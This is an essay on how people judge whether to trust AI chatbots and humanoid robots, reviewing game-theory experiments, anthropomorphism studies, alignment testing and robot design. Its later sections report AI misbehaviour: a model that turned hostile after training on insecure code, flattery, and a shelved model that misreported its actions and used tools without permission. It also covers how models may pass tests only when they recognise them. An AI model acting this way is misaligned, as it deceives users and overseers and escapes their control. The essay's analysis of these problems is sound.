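People cooperated most with partners that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair models did. The broken promises probably did not cause the extra cooperation, because the fair models also agreed to cooperate more often during the conversations, and players who met them expected other people to cooperate too. To find out whether broken promises help, Wang and colleagues would have to vary them separately from the rest of a model's behaviour.

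A language model can also act for someone else. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions for real people, who received the payoffs. Players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 49% of the time when they knew ChatGPT was deciding and 56% when the person was deciding. In a trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a person. A human beneficiary may therefore reduce the penalty people impose on machines, but it does not remove it.

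Mistrust seems to have mattered more here than in the experiments by Karpus's team, since players also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. The design may have encouraged this distinction, because each player made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, whereas someone facing a single partner might never compare the two.

When players could not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as generously as they did towards people, although they expected others to use ChatGPT often. Participants did use it often, letting it make 41% of their decisions when nobody could tell and 38% when the other player would find out. The conflict between honesty and efficiency therefore remains with language models, at least in games without conversation.

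Conversation may largely resolve it. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 students play seven repeated games with the payoffs in the table above, either with GPT-5.2, identified as an AI, or with another student. Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single conversation before each game and 85% with one before every round. When they talked before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human than with the AI, though this gap was only marginally significant and faded in the later games. Both players cooperated in 83% of rounds when one was the AI and in 69% when both were human.

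GPT-5.2 gave people little reason to defect. It began at least nine games out of ten by cooperating and mostly played tit-for-tat, copying its partner's previous move. In games without chat, the human defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down, and the AI then almost always retaliated. Wang's helpful models never retaliated, and their partners changed every round, so people who exploited them faced no consequences.

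Participants seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. An estimated 40% followed tit-for-tat with humans and 0% with the AI, while an estimated 15% cooperated unconditionally with humans and 40% with the AI. These estimates are uncertain, because the strategies look identical until somebody defects, and fewer than one round in six with the talking AI came after a defection.

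The experiment shows that people can cooperate with a machine at a high rate even when it is openly identified as one. It does not show that chat removed a penalty, because no pairs of humans played without chat. The human pairs also came from a different university from the students who chatted with the AI.

The label may matter even less when people cannot single out the machine. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied groups whose members received only anonymous, combined feedback, so no one could easily exploit the machine without exploiting everyone else. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but a partner's label as human or AI did not.

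### What the average leaves out

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared artificial agents with human partners. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning a weaker response to agents than to humans.

| Response | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
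|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust that people reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

The data on behavioural trust were about 13 times as likely if people trust agents and humans equally as if they do not. For reported trust, this ratio was less than 3, so the evidence was ambiguous. People may say they trust machines slightly less even though they depend on them just as much.

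Separating trust from generosity resolves much of the apparent conflict between equal behavioural trust and the experiments in which people treated machines worse. First players in the simplified investment game had to trust their partner, and they trusted people and machines about equally. Second players already had the points and only had to decide whether to share them. Their behaviour towards people and machines differed by about 0.9 standard deviations. This is a difference in generosity, like the large gap in prosocial behaviour that Zhou and colleagues found.

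An average can also hide real differences between studies. If half of all experiments found that people trusted machines more and the other half found that they trusted them less, the average could be zero even though whether the partner was a machine mattered in every experiment. About 61% of the variation in the results on behavioural trust reflected differences between studies rather than chance. In the ChatGPT experiment, trust fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This result can lie outside the confidence interval in the table without contradicting it, because the interval describes the average effect, not the range of effects that single experiments might find.

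The meta-analysis also covers only studies published between 2003 and 2024, so it excludes the experiments from 2025 and 2026. Its category of behavioural trust combines different ways of depending on a partner, such as taking risks and relying on it under uncertainty, even though people may trust a machine's calculations more readily than its fairness.

Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which the agent performed as well as the human partner. People were therefore roughly right to trust the two equally, but these studies cannot show whether people would trust a machine less if it were less trustworthy.

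## Chatbots and human-like talk

A player in a repeated game can check a partner's promises against its actions in the next round, but people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract rarely can. They see only text, so a chatbot's style of talk is its appearance. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and many sound like a patient, well-read friend.

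### Feeling close to a chatbot

Psychologists in Freiburg and Heidelberg tested how close people can feel to a language model after about fifteen minutes. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) recruited 492 university students in Germany for an online version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same increasingly personal questions. Each student answered eight questions, either small talk or deep talk, such as one about their most treasured memory. After each answer, they read one from their partner. Six real students had written some of the partners' answers in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, an early Google language model, had written the others in the voices of six students it had invented.

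In the first study, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was a person. Participants rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. After deep talk, closeness averaged 4.48 for the language model's answers and 3.85 for the real students' answers. After small talk, closeness was higher for the students' answers (4.33 compared with 3.82), but the difference was not statistically significant.

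The language model's advantage seems to have come from giving more personal answers. A word-counting program found more words about the self, emotions and other people in its deep-talk answers, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24). But only twelve partners gave the deep-talk answers, so one or two unusually reserved students could explain much of the difference.

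The real students and the language model had finished their answers before the experiment began, so no partner was listening to the participants. The computer added pauses of a few seconds to make the exchange seem live. The language model's treasured memories were invented. When a person confides in somebody, this gives some evidence of the person's goals, because the listener could laugh at the secret or use it against them, and people avoid giving that power to someone they plan to cheat. Kleinert and colleagues point out that a language model has no such reason to hold back. It can confide in everyone without risk, whatever its goals are.

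In the second study, the researchers told another 170 students that their partner was an AI, although about half of them were reading answers written by real students. These students felt less close to their partners than students who had deep-talk conversations with a partner labelled as human (3.72 compared with 4.17), and they wrote shorter answers. The paper's full title claims that AI outperforms people "only when labelled as human", but "only" is too strong because the label did not significantly change the gap in closeness between AI and human partners. The averages do fit the claim, since they imply a closeness of about 3.7 under the AI label whether an AI or a person wrote the answers.

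Students who feel close to a partner may not trust it more. The participants also played an investment game, but 47% of them sent the maximum, so the results varied too little to analyse. Bastian Schiller, one of the psychologists, still sees a danger that somebody will deliberately manipulate emotional closeness. In Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026), he says regulation will help decide whether this happens or chatbots usefully supplement people's relationships.

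### Intelligence, feelings and advice

A person's beliefs about a chatbot's mind might also affect whether they take its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, as were the participants. They switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted them, but this did not make them more accurate overall.

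Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of various mental states. On average, they gave states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, 59 out of 100, and feelings, such as happiness and fear, 12. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of feeling took it slightly less often. Similarly, in the experiment with written descriptions of robots, players entrusted more money to a robot that could plan, whether or not it could feel pain.

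People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take its advice more (−0.10). A questionnaire alone would therefore have suggested that people rely more on a machine they believe is conscious.

These are correlations, so perhaps people who already relied on ChatGPT came to think of it as intelligent. Feelings might also matter more for advice about a divorce than for a question about the population of Colombia. Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more likely to follow it, probably because nobody told them which answers were right. They had to rely on their ideas about what kind of mind ChatGPT had.

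In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. The companion video changed which mental capacities people thought the models had, so a company's advertising may affect what people think of a chatbot before they use it.

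### A chatbot called Alex

Neither of these experiments varied how human-like the chatbot's talk was. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious. When people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 22% mentioned how fast it replied, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

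By contrast, 43% of the Americans in Colombatto's experiment gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. The two teams used different scales and sampled different countries, which could explain much of the gap. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* also notes that some people who attribute a mind to a chatbot are playing along while others mean it, a difference that a rating on a five-point scale does not show.

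In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each met one of four versions of the chatbot. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex and a picture of a person. It wrote informally, varied the speed of its replies, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest version had a picture of a robot and kept to the facts. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher than the plainest for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But in an investment game, the two groups entrusted almost the same amount to the chatbot (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations).

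Human-like design also did not change people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and value alignment, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think is why it did not affect trust. If so, the participants reasoned well, since a first name and some emojis are no evidence of what a chatbot is for. But even the plainest version used GPT-4o, which converses fluently. That fluency may already have raised trust in every version, which the experiment could not detect without a less fluent chatbot for comparison.

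The effects also differed between countries, which the averages do not show. In Brazil, human-like design raised people's reported trust. In Japan, the version with the human name and informal style, but without the added warmth, lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people used to human-like machines may notice more quickly when a machine's manner is fake. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, and the study made many comparisons, so some of these differences could be due to chance. All four researchers worked at Google, which sells chatbots, when they did the study.

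### Learning from human writing

People's responses to a chatbot's talk do not show whether that talk is evidence of its goals. A chatbot's words are more closely tied to what it does than a robot's moulded smile is, because the same network writes its replies and, when it can use other software, chooses its actions. The network also learned to write from people, who have goals.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the strongest case for taking chatbots' resemblance to people seriously. Writing for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, Marks, Lindsey and Olah divide training into two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how texts continue. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such an ending, a model has to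 represent what each of them wants. In post-training, developers reinforce the answers they prefer from one character, the Assistant. On this account, users are mainly talking to that character, and its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

The theory predicts that training a model to do something will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would do it. For example, after researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Memorising phrases would not explain this connection, but among people, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the same training did not make the model broadly hostile, since writing bad code on request is only following instructions.

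Further evidence comes from patterns of activity inside the models that respond to secrecy, sarcasm or flattery in human writing. When researchers strengthen one of these patterns, the Assistant begins to show the same trait.

The argument from analogy is weaker for machines than for people, but these results restore some of its support. Sober's version of the argument requires a common cause, and human minds did help to cause what a language model has learned. However, the model learned from human writing and does not have a human brain, so a different mechanism could produce the same sentences. The insecure code experiment is therefore better evidence than any amount of friendly conversation, because it tests how a model's traits fit together in situations its developers did not train it for.

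Even if a model's goals are human-like, they may not be compatible with the user's. David's goals are human, for example, but Linda would have been better off asking someone else. Models learn from writing that contains many swindlers and unfaithful friends, as well as stories about machines that turn on their makers. When Marks and colleagues began a private thought for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips", a cliché of stories about AI takeover. It then gave the user a polite answer about trying to be helpful. This shows that a model can write the same pleasant reply for a character with a very different goal, but not that Claude has a secret goal, since the researchers introduced that idea themselves.

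### How stable is the character?

People's characters usually change slowly, so a friend's behaviour last year is a fair guide to this year's. But a chatbot's character can change after a small amount of further training, as happened with the model trained on insecure code. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions that xAI's chatbot Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, and that other models have started flattering users or making up facts. Anthropic tries to give its models good traits, but calls this "more of an art than a science" because the source of a model's traits is poorly understood.

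It is also unclear whether the model has goals beyond those of the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the other, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. It plays the Assistant for reasons that nobody understands, and might stop when those reasons no longer apply. Learning about the Assistant's goals would tell a user most of what matters in the first case, but would be a poor guide to the model's own goals in the second. Marks and colleagues do not know how complete their theory is, and they expect the answer might change as models develop.

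### Pleasant talk without kindness

Critics of reasoning about AI as if it were human first point out that post-training reinforces answers people like. A model whose goal is to help its user and one whose only goal is to get good ratings could give the same polite answer, and training would reinforce both equally. Developers can observe the answer more easily than the goal that produced it.

Much of a chatbot's manner is also deliberate. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's training that directly rewards other human-like behavior, such as expressing distress over repeated harmful requests. They attribute this behavior to the model predicting how a person would react. Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument applies to both kinds of behavior, since the model produces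 each because humans do.

Developers also use safety training to try to stop models from claiming to be conscious or to have emotions, as Kim, Street and colleagues explain in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. A chatbot may therefore deny having feelings because of this training, or claim to have them because it is repeating text it was trained on.

Companies have good reason to make all their chatbots pleasant, since 76% of people in the ten-country study said they would prefer an even more human-like AI. If every company responds to this demand, a chatbot's warmth will be no more informative than a smile that manufacturers put on every robot.

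*Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, suggests that our ancestors had to predict each other to tell friends from enemies, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Because this imagining was never fully separate from their own feelings, they winced when a rock fell on someone else's toe. According to the essay, general kindness grew out of this accident, together with a need for allies and a long history of moral argument. A language model has no body or human-like brain to start from, so it has to learn to predict people in some other way, which need not involve caring about them.

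This is close to Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis about infants, and the account of our ancestors is equally hard to test. The essay acknowledges that the account is oversimplified. It also compares AI to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood. A defender of human-like AI could use the same comparison to argue that a model might become kind without our evolutionary history. Critics could fairly reply that engineers would notice and fix an arm that did not lift, but training on text alone would not necessarily correct a model without kindness, because it could still predict and write kind sentences.

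Human-like talk is better evidence about a model than a moulded face is about a robot. It shows that the model has learned a great deal about human goals, and there is some evidence that the model organises character traits much as people do. But pleasant talk is weak evidence that the model shares the user's goals, because developers select for it directly.

### Which would be worse?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, face a dilemma. If advanced AI works much like a person inside, people can use their own minds to guess what it is trying to do. But developers could also copy such a mind thousands of times, run it faster and let the copies share their best ideas, so it might quickly become far more capable than any person. If it works differently, people lose their most familiar way of understanding it. They could still learn its habits by watching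 it, but those habits might not last once it became more capable and met new situations.

Human-likeness isn't reassuring in itself, either. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* lists properties that researchers fear in advanced AI, including strong goal-directedness, unpredictability and deceptiveness, and notes that humans have them all. The essay tentatively welcomes human-like AI agents because people know from experience how dangerous a capable person can be, and might become alarmed early enough. One reader objects that some people have already fallen in love with their chatbots, and love is blind. The six-country experiment does not clearly support either side, because a more human-like design made people write more but didn't change how much money they entrusted to the chatbot.

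The essay also predicts that AI will resemble people in having goals and solving problems, but will lack the innate mechanisms that make most people care about others. This combination would especially mislead anyone who judges an AI by how it talks, because the AI would be familiar enough to make comparing it with a person seem natural, but would differ from people in the respect that matters most for trust.

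### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In alignment tests, however, it did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

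The model's writing had improved, but its accounts of its own actions had become less honest. A reader could not have discovered this decline from the writing. If a model writes that it has checked a spreadsheet for errors, the sentence looks the same whether or not it opened the file, so a tester has to compare the sentence with a record of what the model did. Whether a model asks permission also has to be judged from its actions, because a polite model can still delete a folder that nobody told it to touch.

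The tests did not show why the model misreported its actions. It might have had a goal of appearing to have finished, which would be a conflict of goals, or it might have lost track of a long task, which would be a lack of ability. These problems would require different remedies, but users could not rely on the model in either case, so OpenAI could decide against the release without knowing the cause.

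### What a passed test shows

Failures like these are easier to interpret than successes. A model that misreports one task in a hundred would still complete a 300-task test without misreporting anything about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If people gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would misreport about 10,000 of them. It could misreport even more often on tasks unlike those in the test. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on an earlier model, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

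The same update clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training the model. This matters because a model may pass a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The system card describes cases in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade or reward it. Suppose models with compatible goals always pass a test and models with conflicting goals pass it 10% of the time. If both kinds were equally common beforehand, a pass raises the probability of compatible goals from 50% to 91%. Now suppose models with conflicting goals recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, but still pass only 10% of the time when they don't. They will pass 55% of the time overall, and a pass raises the probability to only 65%. Testers therefore try to make tests look like ordinary work, which becomes harder as models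 get better at noticing the difference.

Even if no model recognises a test, the test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different actions in it. The search adviser's goal and its user's goal, for example, led to different actions only when threats were common. To distinguish a helpful model from one that aims only for approval, a tester has to create a situation in which the helpful answer is unwelcome. Some important situations are hard to stage convincingly, such as one in which a model could permanently escape human control.

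Behavioral tests are still much better evidence than how a chatbot talks, and companies can act on the results before anyone depends on the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Developers can also look for the internal patterns that Anthropic has linked to character traits. A pattern that helps cause flattery is more closely tied to a model's behavior than a friendly sentence is. But if developers trained models until these patterns looked right, a model might learn to flatter in a way the patterns did not reveal.

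## Humanoid robots in the home

A chatbot with the wrong goals can give bad advice or delete a folder. Companies are now building similar AI models into robots with arms and legs, which can also spill boiling water or fall on somebody. Some want to sell these robots to families, who can't run alignment tests and have to rely on advertisements and first impressions when deciding whether to let one into the house.

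### Human bodies, blank faces

*Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak, 2025) describes how three companies advertise humanoids for the home. Figure shows its robot making coffee and putting away groceries, and Tesla shows Optimus cracking eggs and playing games with a family. 1X promises that its "humanoid companions" will do the chores while their owners do what they love. 1X's robot, Neo, costs about $20,000, according to Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market*. People in San Francisco can hire a robot to vacuum and wipe down counters. Live Science's *Have your say* reports that the startup Tau Robotics dresses its robots in company uniforms and gives them names like Chelsea and Elon. The uniform at least identifies the company responsible for the robot.

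*Humanoid robots at home?* (Alfonseca, 2025) quotes the journalist Evan Ackerman, who in 2025 called the market for humanoids "almost entirely hypothetical". Tau's customers have made it slightly less hypothetical, but the International Federation of Robotics thinks that useful and widely accepted home androids may still be 20 years away. For now, according to Robohub, people will be operating the robots remotely. A family watching Neo load the dishwasher may therefore be watching a robot controlled by a stranger, and Neo looks the same whoever or whatever is in control.

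Manufacturers copy the human body much more closely than the human face. Schmitz (2026) writes in *Uncanny Valley* that humanoids seldom have a human face, and that manufacturers deliberately stop short of what is technically possible. A human body has two practical advantages that a realistic face lacks. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humanoid Factors* that a robot of human size and shape can use the doors, stairs and tools that people already have, and that its developers can train it on the many existing recordings of people doing things.

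Liu and colleagues want people to be able to read a humanoid's posture and gaze. They recommend a neck that can turn the head, and the cameras in it, without turning the body. This cue would be physically connected to what the robot does, because turning its head towards the stove also points its cameras there. But the direction of the head shows only what the robot is looking at, and the robot's owner may care more about where the pictures are sent.

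### Choosing a helper from pictures

Maya Cakmak, a roboticist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues asked people whether they would want such a robot. In the first of two online studies, 40 people in the United States and Britain saw pairs of AI-generated pictures of an older person getting help with a task. One picture showed a humanoid and the other a machine built only for that task, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. Participants said which they would prefer in their home.

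| Task | Humanoid | Single-purpose machine | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Managing medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

A second study asked 36 other people to rate each machine and then rank the two. Overall, 58% ranked the single-purpose machines first and 36% the humanoid. Radka and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer single-purpose machines, but the overall figures only weakly support this. If people were evenly divided, a gap as large as the second study's would still appear in about one sample in five, and the first study's gap is smaller.

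The differences between tasks are much clearer, and may have more to do with familiarity than looks. Far more people chose the single-purpose machine for medication, getting around, stairs and vacuuming, where it resembled products already on sale. For dressing, cooking and laundry, the single-purpose machine was a kind of robot arm that researchers are still developing, and more people chose the humanoid. One participant found the cooking arm "a little scary" because it was holding a sharp utensil. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people an unfamiliar single-purpose machine for vacuuming, or a humanoid that has been on sale for years.

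Participants did not assume that a robot with human legs could use them as well as a person. Although they had been told in the instructions that all the robots were extensively tested and approved by the American regulator, the FDA, they worried that a humanoid carrying someone downstairs might trip, run out of battery or be hacked. One wrote that they would not want this "in a million years".

The humanoid in the pictures had a black, featureless visor, which some participants found eerie. One said it looked like a security camera and that they would feel it was collecting their family's data. Another preferred real robots without a mask, because the mask made it seem that something might be watching. For dressing, medication and stairs, people worried significantly more about their privacy with the humanoid than with the single-purpose machine.

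This inference from appearance to goals is partly right. A household robot needs cameras or other sensors to find its way around, so the visor is a fair reminder that the robot can see. But a robot with friendly cartoon eyes can record just as much, and some robot vacuum cleaners also have cameras. Someone who chose a robot because its face looked less like a camera would feel less watched, but the robot might still send every picture to its manufacturer.

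Participants in the second study also saw photographs of nine real humanoids against a white background, and their opinions differed widely. Ten people named the robot H1 among their favourites, but more people named it among their least favourite than any other robot. Some liked Neo because it looked sleek or human, while one complained that it looked like "a human dressed as a robot". Participants then saw the companies' own pictures of Neo, Figure 02 and Optimus doing housework, and tended to agree that the robots would be useful and safe. Seeing a robot at work may have reassured them, but the pictures were advertisements, so they are poor evidence that the robots can do the work reliably.

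Cakmak's team also asked a panel of six people with disabilities, who already used robots at home, whether they would like a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks. All six said no. One compared it to building a self-driving car by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat. Another's answer became the title of a PC Gamer article, *'It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it'*. Someone being lifted out of bed by a robot needs to trust it more than someone who can walk away from it. Six people are too few to represent disabled users in general, but they knew from experience what using a robot at home is like, while the online participants could only imagine it.

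In an article for IEEE Spectrum, Cakmak concluded that people are more likely to accept companions with simple, cartoon-like features. In a passage quoted by Alfonseca, she added that people may even want home robots with no human features, so that they can see them as tools rather than social agents. They would then trust a robot as they trust a ladder, without falsely believing it to be kind. But a robot that looks like a plain box can also harm its owner's interests to benefit its manufacturer, and people might be less inclined to ask whether it does.

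### Faces for a cushion

The designer of a companion robot might borrow its face from an animal or a cartoon. In Yip and Macdonald (2026), *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that placed virtual faces on a Qoobo, a soft robotic cushion with a wagging tail. The study tested five styles of face (animal, robot, emoji, anime and a simple pair of eyes) and five kinds of sound, from cat noises to music. Volunteers ranked combinations of face and sound by how clearly each expressed an emotion, how much empathy it evoked and how well it suited the robot.

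Animal-like and anime-style faces did best, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026). Josh Yip, one of the two researchers, suggests that anime faces can express more than a real animal's without seeming uncanny. Volunteers identified the robot's emotions more easily from human sounds than from animal sounds, but liked the human sounds less. Pet owners were more likely to treat the animal-like versions as real pets.

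Volunteers said that being able to read the robot's emotions was very important, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. If the same is true of customers, companies have little commercial reason to make a robot's expressions informative. The cushion also had no emotions, so an expression counted as "clear" if people could correctly name it as sadness or joy.

The study was small, and liking a cushion is very different from trusting a machine to handle a kettle. The result for animal faces may also depend on Qoobo's furry body and tail. *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* collected people's comments on robot pets. One person thought that a smaller version of Qoobo avoided the uncanny valley because it did not imitate any particular animal. Another thought that Paro, a robot seal, might fall into the valley because it looks so much like a real pet.

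### Getting used to a robot

Someone who buys a robot will see it every day, and first impressions may not last. *Familiarity Breeds Affinity* (2025) studied employees of an organisation that runs three university canteens. The organisation put Pepper in one canteen for six weeks. The researchers then invited all its employees to rank pictures of ten social robots, including Pepper, by how much they liked them, how human-like they seemed and how acceptable they would be at work. Employees explained their rankings in interviews afterwards.

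In the paper, employees who had dealt with the humanoid robot Pepper themselves viewed it more favourably. But employees weren't randomly assigned to meet it, so those who disliked robots may have avoided it. The researchers also collected the rankings only afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much anyone's opinion had changed.

The interviews suggested several reasons for the difference. Some employees found Pepper cute, and some seem to have relied on the affect heuristic, which means judging something to be good because it feels pleasant. Others had seen what Pepper could do and were less uncertain about it. Finding a robot cute or pleasant makes people comfortable with it without telling them anything about it. Seeing what it can do teaches them something, but mainly about its abilities. An employee who has watched Pepper greet customers for six weeks may still have no idea what happens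 to the recordings of their conversations.

Experimenters can make people warm to robots much faster. In *My robot friend*, 15 students exchanged personal details with a robot, using a version of the procedure that made German students feel close to a language model. They then felt more positive about robots, and saw them as warmer and more humanlike, than 13 students who had no such conversation. In *'Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship' as a tool to improve attitudes towards robots*, Bağcı, Akay and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure with 103 students, designed to improve attitudes both to robots and to groups of people the participants had not met, such as refugees.

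A scripted exchange of secrets is easier to defend as a way to reduce prejudice against refugees than wariness of robots. Prejudice against refugees is a mistake about people, which a friendly conversation can help correct. But wariness of a particular robot might be justified, and the exchange would reduce it whether or not it was.

In November 2026 the University of Potsdam also reported that interaction is decisive for whether people accept robots (Zimmermann, 2026, press release, *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?*). However, Ayaz and colleagues found that errors by an expressive humanoid can make people more suspicious, so contact does not always help. Acceptance is also desirable only if the robot deserves it.

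Suppose that half of all household robots secretly sell their owners' recordings and half do not, and that both kinds fold 95% of the laundry correctly. After a hundred well-folded loads, an owner has good reason to trust the robot to fold laundry, but the probability that it is selling recordings is still 50%, because both kinds fold equally well. The owner would learn more from situations where the manufacturer's interests differ from the family's. For example, the owner could refuse to let the robot upload video and see whether it still works, or ask it for a shopping list and check whether it favours brands that pay the manufacturer.

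### Should intelligent machines look human?

David Hanson, whose company makes robots with human-like faces, thinks engineers should make machines as human as they can. In the article quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Will building humanlike robots promote friendly AI?*, he argues that machines may one day become generally intelligent, and that they will be safe only if they understand and care about people. He thinks it will be too late by then to ask them to adopt human values, so engineers should start now to raise robots as kind members of the human family. Hanson concedes that robots do not yet have love or compassion, but he thinks only people who aim for these qualities have a chance of building them.

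This is a good argument for trying to give machines a humane character, but it doesn't show that they need a human face. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes human-like appearance, such as a head, face and limbs, from human-like behaviour, such as conversation and following social norms. Hanson's goal requires the behaviour and whatever produces it. He could answer that people will treat a robot as family, and so teach it kindness, only if it looks as though it belongs in the family. But language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, without having a face. A convincing face might even discourage the work Hanson wants, since customers who already feel that their robot loves them have little reason to pay for a better one.

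A more modest proposal is to match a machine's looks to its abilities. Liu and colleagues argue that a human shape leads people to expect human understanding and social skill, and that a robot that falls short can confuse them, lead to misuse or lose their trust. If a robot has ears and chats fluently, for example, people will expect it to stop when someone shouts. Retzer and Niessen (2026), in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, note that people also judge robots badly for being more autonomous than expected, so a robot that looks too simple can also cause problems.

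Matching a robot's appearance to its abilities is difficult because no single look can represent an uneven set of abilities. A humanoid may speak fluently but handle cups clumsily, and a software update may improve either skill overnight. Designers could partly solve this with signals that change, such as a light that shows when the robot is listening. But a robot that looks exactly as capable as it is could still work against its owner, so this proposal would help people judge how far to trust a robot's abilities but do little to help them judge whether to trust its goals.

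Schwitzgebel, who developed the mimicry argument with Pober, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo propose a different kind of match in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025). They argue that a machine should evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status, meaning how much its interests matter for their own sake. A machine without feelings should not look so lovable that someone would run into a burning house to save it, and one that can suffer should not look like a toaster, because people would then mistreat it without thinking. By this standard, giving a cushion the face that arouses the most empathy may go too far, though the harm is slight if everyone knows it is a toy.

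The policy is hard to apply because experts disagree about which machines, if any, could have feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise this problem, and also that of respecting adults who simply want a cute robot. A designer could try to make uncertain cases look uncertain, but it is unclear what such a face would look like, and it might just be creepy. The policy also doesn't settle whether a machine shares its owner's goals, since a machine can deserve moral concern and still want something incompatible with them.

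Others would ban robots that nobody can tell from people. They argue that people lower their guard around someone who looks trustworthy because they assume that anyone with a human body has ordinary human restraints. A company that builds a perfect android can benefit from that assumption without giving the machine those restraints. Two androids can also look identical, so a family that has come to rely on one over several months might open the door to another that a thief controls. An android could even copy a particular person's appearance. Supporters of a ban want the difference between robots and people to be obvious at once, so that nobody has to ask or look for a mark on the neck.

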